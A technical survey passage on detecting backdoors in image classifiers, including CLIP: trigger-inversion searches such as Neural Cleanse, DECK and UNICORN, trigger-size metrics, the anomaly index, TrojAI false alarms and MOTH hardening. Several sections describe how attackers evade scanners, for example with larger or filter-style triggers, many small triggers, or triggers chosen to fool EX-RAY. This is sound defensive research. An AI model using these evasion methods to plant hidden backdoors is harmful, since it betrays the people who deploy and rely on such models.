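Compressing a model can also distort the search's results. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) ran Neural Cleanse on a poisoned CIFAR-10 network before and after converting its weights to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. Before the conversion, the trigger for the backdoored class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 over all classes. Afterwards, the search gave 27.9 for every class. According to the paper, rounding the weights creates plateaus and jumps, where gradients give little guidance. The true distances for all classes are very unlikely to have fallen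 to exactly the same value, so 27.9 is probably an artifact of the search.

### Searching without gradients, or without a size to minimise

One way to escape a local minimum is to accept a worse patch from time to time. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated annealing. It randomly changes the patch's colours, shape or position, and keeps the change if the patch works better. It also keeps some changes that make the patch worse, often at first and then less and less. Given unlimited time, this procedure reaches the best patch, but the paper uses 10,000 steps, which don't guarantee that result.

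The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works when the tester can't inspect the model's internals. Instead of a yes-or-no result, Popovic and colleagues give each image a smooth score based on how far the target class's probability is above or below that of the most likely other class. The plain success rate would be a poor guide for the search, because a small improvement to a patch usually doesn't change the model's answer on any image.

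*DeBackdoor* limits the size of the patch and looks for the highest success rate, whereas measuring minimal trigger size means setting a required success rate and looking for the smallest patch. A tester could still use it to find the minimal size by lowering the limit until no patch reaches the required rate. The limit matters because large patches can succeed even in clean models. On 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels did so almost every time, since they were large enough to cover the digit.

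Several other recent methods have also stopped searching for the smallest patch, because their main purpose is to detect backdoors. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It adds a faint pattern to the whole image, changing no colour value by more than 4 out of 255, and tries to raise the target class's score as far as possible above that of any other class. Because the size is fixed in advance, the test shows how well a trigger of that size works, not how small a trigger could be. *InverTune* (2025), also designed for CLIP, still uses the mask and pattern and typically converges on a trigger within a few hundred steps.

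*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, searches for changes to activations in an early layer of the network instead of to pixels. This may expose a backdoor, but it doesn't give a trigger size in pixels.

A search for a trigger can make the classifier predict any class by drawing some of that class's own features, such as a beak for the bird class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adds a penalty for using those features, so that a planted trigger stands out more clearly. The penalty would be a disadvantage when measuring robustness, because an attacker is free to use those features.

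Accurate recovery is still difficult. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that it gets harder as models grow and image resolution rises, and that triggers covering the full image are especially hard to recover. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion is also difficult when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary image content.

### Computing cost

For universal triggers, the number of searches equals the number of classes, $N$. Wang and colleagues ran their largest test of the full procedure on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, for a total of 5.2 hours. They estimate that the procedure could take up to 17 days for more complicated models.

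Finding label-specific triggers requires a search for every ordered pair of classes, or $N(N-1)$ searches for $N$ classes. At 14.6 seconds per search, scanning the face-recognition model would take about 278 days. Even the faster method of Tao, Shen and colleagues, at about four minutes per trigger, would take more than seven years to scan an ImageNet classifier on the same equipment.

Wang and colleagues save time by stopping most searches early. After about ten rounds, they continue only with the 100 classes that have the smallest triggers so far, plus 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time for the face-recognition model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

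The shortcut can fail because the class that ends up with the smallest trigger may not have the smallest one at the start. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tracked the searches in 400 poisoned models. After two rounds for each class, the true target class had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models. With further searching, this rose to about 90%.

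Their alternative is based on the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. A quick check first drops classes that rarely score highly on clean images, which reduced the 1,000 ImageNet classes to about 20. After a short trial of every remaining class or class pair, the program usually continues with the one whose trigger is smallest or shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, in case a trigger that shrinks slowly at first turns out to be small. Scanning an ImageNet model for a universal trigger took 224 seconds, compared with 61 hours for Neural Cleanse. For label-specific triggers, Shen and colleagues report a little over an hour, compared with two weeks.

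These savings help in finding one unusually small trigger, since the other searches can stop as soon as they look unpromising. They help much less in calculating a model's average class distance, which needs a finished search for every pair. For the TrojAI models, where evaluating one model and its hardened versions usually took days, Tao and colleagues measured only 100 randomly chosen class pairs per model. A random sample can give a fair estimate of the average, but it may miss the pair with the smallest class distance.

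## Measuring triggers that change the whole image

A trigger can change the whole image instead of adding a patch. In a filter attack, the trigger is an Instagram-style photo filter, and the poisoned model gives any picture with that filter the label the attacker chose. WaNet bends the picture slightly, so that straight lines become wavy. Blend lays a faint cartoon or noise pattern over the picture. Each attack applies the same rule to every picture, but the pixel changes from a filter or warp differ from picture to picture.

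Counting changed pixels is almost useless for measuring the size of a trigger that changes the whole image. In a 32-by-32 image, a filter that darkens everything by 2% changes nearly all 1,024 pixels, and so does a filter that turns the picture almost black. If the smallest working filter is the faint one for one model and the dark one for another, the two models appear equally robust by pixel count.

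The L1 mask size in Neural Cleanse is a little better because it also includes how strongly the trigger covers each pixel. A cartoon blended in at 20% strength has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, the same as a solid patch of roughly 14 by 14 pixels. But a mask and a pattern can't reproduce many filters, because they multiply each pixel's original value by $1-m$, which is never more than 1. They can reproduce a filter that fades every pixel towards orange, but a filter that makes every pixel 1.2 times as bright would need $m = -0.2$. They can't reproduce a warp either, because each pixel's new value comes from its neighbours.

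### A space and a metric

In their study of normally trained models, Tao and colleagues propose a general definition of size that covers all these triggers. They start from the requirement that a trigger should not change what a person sees in the picture. Since nobody has a formula for human perception, they use a distance as a substitute. The tester chooses a space in which to judge changes, a function $h$ that converts an image into a point in that space, and a metric $\Phi$ that gives the distance between two points. A trigger $g$ is small enough if

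$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a chosen bound. For a patch, the space is the image itself and $\Phi$ counts the changed pixels. For a filter, $h$ can be an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numerical features, and $\Phi$ measures how far those features move.

The metric has to give the same distance in both directions between two points, even though class distance usually does not.

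Tao and colleagues sort published attacks on image classifiers into four categories:

| Space and norm | What has to stay small | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, L0 | number of pixels changed | a patch, as in BadNets |
| Pixels, L2 | Euclidean length of the whole change | the warp in WaNet |
| Pixels, L-infinity | largest change to any pixel | the faint overlay in Blend |
| Features, L2 | Euclidean length of the change in features | a photo filter |

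Filters need a space of their own because they can change pixel values a great deal while leaving the scene easy to recognise.

Tao and colleagues also looked for triggers in frequency space, which describes an image as a sum of waves, with fine detail in the high frequencies. With an L1 bound of 0.05 in that space, they found triggers for 20 normally trained models. On average, these triggers sent 89.40% of inputs to one chosen class. In the image, the changes look like raindrops or ripples.

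The search within a category adds a penalty to the classification loss. The penalty is proportional to $(\Phi/\beta)^b$, where $\Phi$ is the trigger's size, $\beta$ is the bound and $b$ is greater than 1, so it rises more steeply as the trigger grows. If $b$ is 2, for example, the penalty is four times as large for a trigger at twice the bound as for one at the bound. As with *DeBackdoor*, a tester has to lower the bound step by step to find the minimal trigger size.

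The bounds are the weakest part of the scheme. Tao and colleagues took them from the sizes of the triggers in published attacks, so some categories are much stricter than others. One attack in the pixel-count category replaces half the picture with half of another picture. With a bound that loose, the search reached an average success rate of 99.95% on 20 CIFAR-10 models, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. Such a trigger is hard to call small, and a person might no longer give the picture its original label.

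Retraining experiments provide better evidence that the categories capture different weaknesses. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on patch triggers, which cut the success rate of newly generated patches from 95% to 27%. The success rate of triggers that change the picture's style, for instance by giving it the colours of a sunrise, fell only from 90% to 73%. When the network was retrained on feature-space triggers instead, the success rate of style triggers fell to 36%, while patches still worked 82% of the time. The experiment used only one network, but it suggests that a model's minimal patch size is a poor guide to its resistance to style triggers.

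### How DECK measures a filter

*DECK* quantifies the fourth category. It uses an encoder and a decoder that are separate from the classifier under test. The encoder consists of the early layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, up to the first pooling layer, and its weights stay fixed. DECK trains the decoder once, also on ImageNet, to reconstruct the original images from their features.

Exact reproduction is impossible, because pooling keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values. The decoder has to fill in the other three, which DECK does with random values. A fixed rule, such as copying the surviving value four times, would force neighbouring values into fixed proportions and limit the changes the decoder could draw.

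DECK measures class distance with the same settings as the patch recipe: 100 images of the victim class, a 90% threshold and the smallest of three runs. Each run works as follows:

1. Rescale each image's colours so that all the images have the same mean and spread in red, green and blue. The search chooses these means and spreads.
2. Run the images through the encoder to get their features.
3. Divide the features into a grid of regions, and replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Each region has its own weights, which the search also chooses.
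4. Turn the altered features back into pictures with the decoder, and give these to the classifier.
5. Adjust the numbers in steps 1 and 3 to lower the loss, and repeat for 300 epochs.

The trigger consists of the numbers chosen in steps 1 and 3, which are the same for every image.

A simplified case with one small block of pixels shows what the weighted sums can do. If $x_0$ is a pixel's value, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are its neighbours' values, and $u_0$ to $u_3$ are the weights, the pixel changes by

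$$\delta_0 = (u_0-1)x_0 + u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + u_3x_3.$$

With $u_0 = 0.9$ and the other weights at zero, every pixel becomes 10% darker. With $u_0 = u_1 = 0.5$, each pixel becomes the average of itself and one neighbour, which blurs the picture and shifts it slightly. The separate regions matter for filters such as Toaster, which turns the middle of a picture dark orange and lightens the edges. Regional weights reproduced this effect, but a single set of weights for the whole picture produced a uniform tint.

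DECK can also imitate patterns that look nothing like a filter. On a CIFAR-10 network poisoned with a striped pattern, DECK's recovered trigger had a 97% success rate, compared with 39% for ABS's.

The loss balances misclassification against visible change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\big(0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}\big).$$

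The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the target class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$ measures how far the picture's features have moved. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}}$ is based on structural similarity, a standard score for how well one picture preserves another's structure. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$ keeps the colours chosen in step 1 close to the average of the clean images. The weight $\alpha$ changes during the search, as $\lambda$ does in Neural Cleanse.

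The size of the trigger on one image is the mean squared difference between the features of the clean picture, $a_i$, and those of the altered one, $\hat a_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of features. If four features change from (2, 5, 1, 4) to (3, 5, 1, 1), the size is (1 + 0 + 0 + 9)/4 = 2.5.

Because the distance is squared, doubling every change in the features quadruples it, and a distance 60% greater corresponds to feature changes only about 26% greater. Squaring also breaks one of Tao and colleagues' rules for a metric, that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives a total of only 1 + 1 = 2. Taking the square root would solve both problems.

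The average class distance in a normally trained CIFAR-10 network was 22.62. DECK found a change of colour tone that made a normally trained ImageNet classifier label 96% of fish as birds. This change had a size of 19.97 on one of the pictures. Most of the photo filters planted in two poisoned ImageNet models had similar or larger sizes.

Like a patch search, DECK gives only an upper bound on the smallest trigger size. It can also miss the minimum because it doesn't minimise feature distance alone. It may return a trigger that moves the features further but keeps the picture smoother or more similar in structure.

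### What the encoder builds into the number

The measured size of a trigger depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the change it makes. A change that a person would notice at once can measure as almost nothing if the encoder barely responds to it, while a harmless change that people overlook can measure as large. DECK's encoder was trained on everyday photographs, but DECK also uses it to measure changes to pictures of house numbers and traffic signs.

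A fixed encoder at least measures distance the same way for every classifier. The classifier's own features would be worse for comparing models, since extra training could stretch them and increase the measured distance without making the model any harder to fool. DECK's stated reason for using a fixed encoder is that each new classifier would otherwise need its own decoder, which takes a lot of computing and the original training data.

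Even with a fixed encoder, distances are hard to compare across datasets. After adversarial training, ten TrojAI networks that classify synthetic traffic signs had an average distance of 4.01, while a small network that classifies real US traffic signs had a distance of 97.82. A 24-fold gap in robustness to filters is hard to believe, and the images in the two datasets differ a great deal, so distances are safer to compare within one dataset.

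DECK's extra training increased class distances by 53% when it used features from the first pooling layer, but by only 10% when it used features from the second. The paper attributes the difference to errors in decoding the deeper features. The first layer therefore did better because the decoder could produce good images from its features, which doesn't show that those features match human perception best.

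As a check, DECK's distances can be compared with those from a simpler search that looks only for filters:

| Normally trained network | DECK's search | Filter search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.62 | 39.04 |
| House numbers | 36.40 | 23.30 |

The two searches give different results for which network is easier to attack. If both columns use the same scale, as the paper implies by comparing them side by side, the filter search also found smaller triggers than DECK did for the house-number network. DECK's figure for that network would then be at least 56% too high.

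### Letting the search choose the space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, go a step further and make the space part of the search. They write an image with a trigger as

$$\tilde x = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big).$$

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with an added function $\phi$, which converts the image into another space before applying the mask $m$ and the pattern $t$. The inverse, $\phi^{-1}$, converts the result back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the trigger is an ordinary patch or overlay. UNICORN uses two neural networks as $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$, and trains them together with the mask and pattern.

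UNICORN limits this flexible search. Converting an image to the new space and back must return nearly the same image, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new space, and the structural similarity between the clean and altered images must stay above 0.85. The trigger must also override the rest of the image. To test this, UNICORN combines the internal activations most affected by the trigger with the remaining activations from a different, clean image, and checks that the model still predicts the target class. Without this last requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one network design.

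With ten clean images per class, UNICORN did far better than Neural Cleanse on triggers that aren't patches. On one CIFAR-10 network design, the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered worked on 92% of test images when the planted trigger was a patch, but on only 62% when it was a warp. The patterns that UNICORN recovered worked on more than 99% in both cases. Neural Cleanse flagged two of 20 models poisoned with filters, while UNICORN flagged all 20. Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models.

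This flexibility makes minimal trigger size harder to measure. UNICORN builds a new space for each search, so a mask covering 10% of the space for one model may represent a much larger change than a 10% mask for another. Structural similarity would be a better measure because it compares the original and triggered images directly. A tester could raise the required similarity until the search no longer found a working trigger, then compare models by the similarity level at which the search failed.

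### Small in the picture, large inside the model

A trigger that barely changes the picture can still leave obvious traces inside the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten backdoor attacks in three spaces. Input-space measures compare the picture with and without the trigger. Feature-space measures test whether pictures with the trigger form a separate group in the poisoned model's features. Parameter-space measures test whether parts of the network respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output. The study used four image datasets and three network designs, but its main comparison covers only ResNet18.

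The study measured planted triggers, not minimal ones, but its results do show how much the choice of space matters. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Training images poisoned | Success rate | Change to picture (L2) | Separation of features | Strongest internal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 2.84 | 0.507 | 3.90 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 2.84 | 0.355 | 8.03 |
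| BppAttack | 5% | 99.8% | 0.53 | 0.500 | 8.50 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | 9.98 | −0.007 | 2.15 |
| DFBA | none | 100% | 2.99 | – | 413 |

The separation score is near 0 when pictures with and without the trigger are mixed, and approaches 1 when they form two distinct groups. The last column gives the largest change that the trigger causes in any channel of the final convolutional layer.

BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the picture. Its trigger is less than a fifth the size of the BadNets patch, but at the same poisoning rate it separates the features almost equally well and causes more than twice the internal response. Narcissus, which poisons images without changing their labels, changes the picture far more than BadNets does but leaves much weaker traces inside the model at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. At 5%, most of this difference in traces disappears, and the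 separation score for Narcissus rises to 0.491.

DFBA needs no poisoned data because the attacker edits the model's weights directly. Its patch is about as large as BadNets's, but it causes an internal response around 100 times as strong as that of BadNets at 5%. The edit affects only one channel in each layer, so an average over many channels can hide it. On one measure that averages this way, DFBA scored 10.2 and BadNets 16.2.

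Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether different measures ranked the attacks in the same order, using 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. A rank correlation of +1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Pairs of input-space measures had an average correlation of +0.69 within each dataset. The average was −0.09 between input and feature measures, and −0.28 between input and parameter measures. The L-infinity norm was the main exception to the agreement among input-space measures. On CIFAR-10, Blend changes the image about 17 times as much as BadNets under L1, but less than a quarter as much under L-infinity.

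The negative correlations are weak, and they partly reflect which attacks the study included. Several of the ten were designed to stay small in one space, so the correlations don't prove that shrinking a trigger in the picture must make it more conspicuous inside the model. Failed attacks can also look small because the model never learned the backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks with a success rate below 80%, still no attack was smallest in all three spaces, but the smallest results in feature and parameter space were each based on a single successful run.

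## Spotting a poisoned model by its unusually small trigger

To check whether a classifier has been poisoned, Wang and colleagues compare the sizes of the smallest triggers found for each of its classes. If an attacker has planted a small trigger, the size found for the target class should be unusually small compared with the others. A single size isn't enough to judge by, because sizes vary so much between datasets and between searches. A trigger of 50 pixels might be tiny for one network and ordinary for another.

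### The anomaly index

The test starts with the search described earlier, which gives the size $s_i$ of the smallest universal trigger found for each class $i$. The tester takes the median $M$ of these sizes and works out how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of class $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{|s_i - M|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

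Wang and colleagues flag a class as poisoned if its anomaly index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median trigger across classes. They ignore unusually large triggers, which only show that a class is hard to reach.

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD to a standard deviation when values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Half of such values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is about 1.4826. An index of 2 therefore means roughly two standard deviations from the median.

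Suppose a search of a ten-class model finds triggers of sizes 12, 40, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 63 and 66. The median is 57.5, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 4.5, and the typical spread is 1.4826 × 4.5, or about 6.67.

| Trigger size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45.5 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| 52 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 55 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 57 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 58 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
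| 60 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 61 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 63 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 66 | 8.5 | 1.3 |

Any trigger size below about 44 counts as an outlier here, so the test flags two classes. The trigger of size 12 looks planted, but the one of size 40 could easily be a false alarm, for example because that class resembles several others. Repeated measurements of the same network can differ by several units, so a class near the threshold might be flagged on one run but not the next.

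The median and the MAD work better than the mean and standard deviation because they hardly change when one class is extreme. The outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation, which are 52.4 and 15.1 in this example, so using them would give the trigger of size 12 a score of only 2.7.

The index is a poor measure of robustness because it depends only on the triggers' relative sizes. If all ten triggers were a tenth as large, every index would stay the same, although the model would be far easier to attack.

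### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models and their clean counterparts. Every poisoned model had an index above 3, and no clean model reached 2. In each poisoned model, the target class had the smallest trigger.

In four of the poisoned models, the test flagged only the target class. In the face-recognition model with the square trigger, it also flagged one clean class, and in the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 clean classes. Wang and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm because the flagged classes are easier to reach than most, and retraining the model to resist their triggers reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

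Chance could explain much of the result for YouTube Face. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the 1,283 classes. By the same calculation, a clean ten-class model would be falsely flagged about one time in five. The normal distribution is only a rough guide, though, because none of the 1,283 classes in the clean YouTube Face model crossed the threshold.

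The faster version of the test, which abandons most searches early, gave the YouTube Face model almost the same index (3.92 instead of 3.91) and wrongly flagged nine classes.

### Triggers that don't stand out

An attacker can defeat the test by using a larger trigger. In the traffic-sign network, the index fell below 2 once the planted white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must change before the model assigns it to one of the other classes. Wang and colleagues could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image in the YouTube Face model, but only up to 18% in the ten-class model for handwritten digits. A patch that large is easy to see. An attacker can instead use a photo filter as the trigger, which is less conspicuous and which Neural Cleanse usually misses, as the UNICORN experiments showed.

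An attacker can also evade the test by planting many small triggers, which shift the median and MAD used to judge each class. Suppose the attacker in the ten-class example brings the five smallest triggers down to 12 each. The median falls to 35 and the MAD rises to 23, so each planted trigger scores only 0.7 and the test flags nothing. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 poisoned classes out of 10 for digits, 24 out of 65 for faces of public figures and 375 out of 1,283 for YouTube Face. For traffic signs, detection became very difficult with more than 8 of the 43 classes poisoned. Even then, every poisoned traffic-sign class had a smaller trigger than every clean one, so a person looking through the sizes could have noticed the poisoned classes that the index missed. With only two classes, as in many text classifiers, the index can't single out either.

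A search for universal triggers can miss a label-specific one. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of classes instead and looking for outliers. This worked on a digit model with one poisoned pair, but they did not test it on anything larger.

Attackers can make label-specific triggers harder to find by also adding the trigger to images of other classes and keeping their correct labels. The model then learns to respond only when the trigger appears on the intended victim class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that alters a single pixel. Neural Cleanse identified the backdoor and its target in 78% of trials with ordinary poisoning, but in only 10% when the training data also included the correctly labeled trigger images.

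Better searches can't close every gap, because under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Small triggers in clean models

The test can also fail on models that nobody has poisoned. Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a normally trained ImageNet classifier assign one chosen label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger they show from a poisoned ImageNet model.

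Some of these natural triggers are easy to understand. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet classifier that misclassified 78% of hummingbirds as juncos when a 25-by-25-pixel patch appeared in the corner. The patch contained something like a junco's eyes and beak. Other triggers, such as the turtle-to-bird pattern, look meaningless to a person.

Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet (40 for images, 14 for text and two for computer code) and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Of three existing scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and the best found 65.

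The gap between 65 and 315 exaggerates how much the older scanners missed, because they searched only for patches. The new search also covered filters, overlays and other changes, and some of its size limits were generous. The results for patches alone are more relevant to Neural Cleanse. Across 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 models, the best universal patches succeeded 88% of the time on average, and more than 75% of the time in every model.

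Natural triggers can make a clean model look poisoned when a few classes are much easier to reach than the rest, or when a scanner flags any trigger below a fixed size. If every class has an equally small trigger, the anomaly index stays low because none is an outlier.

The training images seem to be the main source of natural triggers. Tao and colleagues computed triggers that worked on three networks, then tried them on other networks trained on the same images. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, despite the networks' different designs. Training a new model on the same data may therefore reproduce the weakness.

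### False alarms in TrojAI

TrojAI tested scanners on large sets of clean and poisoned models. In its second round, the models classified synthetic traffic signs placed on street scenes, and some signs were nearly identical. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as poisoned.

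This was a common mistake. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models from that round, it flagged 180 of 252 poisoned models, but also 332 of 552 clean ones. The team appears to have used a fixed size limit instead of the anomaly index, so the figures are better evidence about small triggers in general than about the index.

No single limit on trigger size would have worked well. The planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner needs a high limit to catch the largest ones. But with a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

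Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry and counted the clean test models that at least half of these entries wrongly flagged as poisoned. They found 2 out of 72 in the second round, 11 out of 144 in the third and 6 out of 144 in the fourth. Many of the false alarms therefore probably depended on the scanner. However, some of the best entries already included extra steps to remove false alarms, and some teams used methods other than trigger inversion.

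Evidence from the programme also suggests that planted triggers work more reliably than natural ones. In a later round, its evaluators computed patches for clean and poisoned models. Among small patches placed on the traffic sign, only those for poisoned models had very high success rates. When the victim class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches with success rates above 80% produced the attacker's chosen label, in effect rediscovering the backdoor. A scanner could use this difference by requiring a very high success rate. But many of these models had been adversarially trained, which tends to weaken natural triggers, and the 22-by-22-pixel ImageNet patch shows that ordinary models can have very reliable natural triggers.

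### Hardening clean models first

One remedy is to make clean models harder to attack before scanning, so that a planted trigger stands out more. Tao and colleagues tested this in their work on class distance, using their hardening method, MOTH. The leading scanner in TrojAI's fourth round had wrongly flagged 32 clean models. After they hardened those models, it flagged six, and the models lost an average of 0.13% in accuracy.

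Tao and colleagues report that the scanner still caught as many poisoned models as before, but they hardened only the 32 clean models, so this result was guaranteed. Someone with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is poisoned, and hardening a poisoned model could remove the evidence the scanner needs.

The method makes more sense for suppliers. Tao and colleagues propose that a supplier harden a model before release and publish its class distances. If one class were later much easier to reach in a buyer's copy, the buyer would have reason to suspect tampering.

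Hardening can't do much for classes that really look alike. One of the six remaining false alarms came from two signs that differed by a single arrow. MOTH more than doubled the distance between them, from 1,842 to 3,964 (counting each colour separately), but that was still less than the 4,215 measured for a planted trigger.

TrojAI's organisers had already tried something similar by introducing adversarial training in the third round. Liu and colleagues found that ABS produced fewer false alarms in that round than in the second, although there were still many when the size limit was high. But Reese and colleagues found that in some rounds, the clean models that most teams got wrong tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. They did not establish that the training caused the errors.

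### Discounting a class's ordinary features

A scanner can instead check whether a trigger is made of features that normally distinguish the victim class from the target class. EX-RAY, the method of Liu and colleagues, does this after another scanner has found a trigger. It looks for the smallest set of internal units whose activations separate the two classes. Swapping those activations between victim and target images must also swap the model's predictions. EX-RAY then finds the set that separates victim images with the trigger from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural.

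On the second-round TrojAI models, EX-RAY cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73, but it also dismissed some real backdoors, so the number of poisoned models caught fell from 180 to 127. In one case that EX-RAY missed after an ABS scan, the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border. An attacker who knows about EX-RAY could choose such a trigger.

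Class subspace orthogonalization, published in December 2025, uses the penalty mentioned earlier to discount ordinary features during the search. The search can reach a clean class only through that class's usual features, so the penalty should make clean classes harder to reach without blocking a planted shortcut.

The method uses ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the model needs to recognise that class. During the trigger search, it adds a penalty when an image with the trigger has features that point in a similar direction to those of the target class. The paper tests several scanners with this penalty added, including Neural Cleanse, on ten clean models per dataset and ten poisoned models per attack, with five runs per model. The attacks used the lowest poisoning rates at which they still worked, which made the backdoors harder to detect.

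These results are for Neural Cleanse without and with the penalty, when the planted trigger was universal. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target class.

| Dataset | False alarms | BadNets patch detected | WaNet warp detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% → 30% | 90% → 100% | 26% → 54% |
| German traffic signs | 38% → 26% | 72% → 82% | 72% → 78% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | 90% → 72% | 100% → 100% | 38% → 36% |

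The penalty usually improved detection but was less successful at preventing false alarms. On CIFAR-10, false alarms rose by one run out of 50. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse still flagged 72% of clean runs as poisoned, far too many for a buyer to rely on it. All of these rates are uncertain because there were only ten clean models per dataset.

The best results came from adding the same penalty to MMBD, a scanner that doesn't measure trigger size. For each class, MMBD searches for an image that raises that class's score as far as possible above all the others, then flags a class whose lead is unusually large. With the penalty, it detected the BadNets patch in 92% of runs on CIFAR-10, 78% on traffic signs and 98% on TinyImageNet, with false-alarm rates of 4%, 14% and 12%. Trigger size may therefore not be the best signal for detecting tampering, although MMBD's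 score doesn't show how large a trigger an attacker would need.

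## Ranking defences by the size of trigger they force

To score a defence by trigger size, a tester measures the class distances in a model before and after applying the defence. If the smallest working triggers have grown, the model is harder to attack. Tao and colleagues introduced this score together with MOTH, their hardening method. *DECK* uses the same score but measures distance in features instead of patch size.

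### The score

Let $d_{i\to j}$ be the distance from class $i$ to class $j$ before the defence, and $\hat d_{i\to j}$ the distance afterwards. For a model with $n$ classes, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\hat d_{i\to j}-d_{i\to j}}{d_{i\to j}},$$

which is the average percentage change over all ordered pairs of classes. A model with three classes has six such pairs:

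| Pair | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| B to A | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| A to C | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| C to A | 50 | 55 | +10% |
| B to C | 80 | 72 | −10% |
| C to B | 100 | 110 | +10% |

The changes add up to 180%, so the score is 180/6, or +30%. The average distance rises by only 17%, from 56.7 to 66.2. The score is higher because it gives more weight to pairs that start close together. For example, 20 extra pixels count as 100% for A to B, but would count as 20% for C to B. This weighting makes some sense, since an attacker will look for the short distances first.

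The two averages can move in opposite directions. In one TrojAI model that *DECK* tested, MOTH lowered the average distance from 4.69 to 4.61, but its score was +27.76%.

The score can also obscure the smallest distance, which matters most. Suppose another defence leaves the distance from A to B at 20 and increases the other five by 36% each. Its score is also +30%, but an attacker can still use a trigger of size 20, whereas the first defence forces a trigger of size 40 or more. Reporting the smallest distance next to the score would be useful.

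### How MOTH hardens a model

MOTH takes a trained model and trains it further on images that carry small working triggers but keep their correct labels. The model learns to ignore those triggers, so an attacker needs larger ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each class, search for a universal trigger and record how much the search lowers the loss for images of every other class. A large drop suggests two very different classes, whose distance probably has room to grow.
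2. Choose a pair of classes. Usually this is the pair that looks most promising, but 30% of the time it is a random one.
3. Search for the smallest patch in each direction, from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$, starting from the patches found for that pair last time.
4. Stamp the patches on images of their victim classes, keep the correct labels and train the model on the result.
5. Record how much the two distances changed and go back to step 2. Stop when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a preset amount.

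Training on one direction at a time pushes the boundary back and forth between the two classes. When Tao and colleagues tried this on planes and deer, the distance from plane to deer temporarily shrank while the distance from deer to plane kept growing. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, training on both directions at once raised the score from +78.90% to +108.62%.

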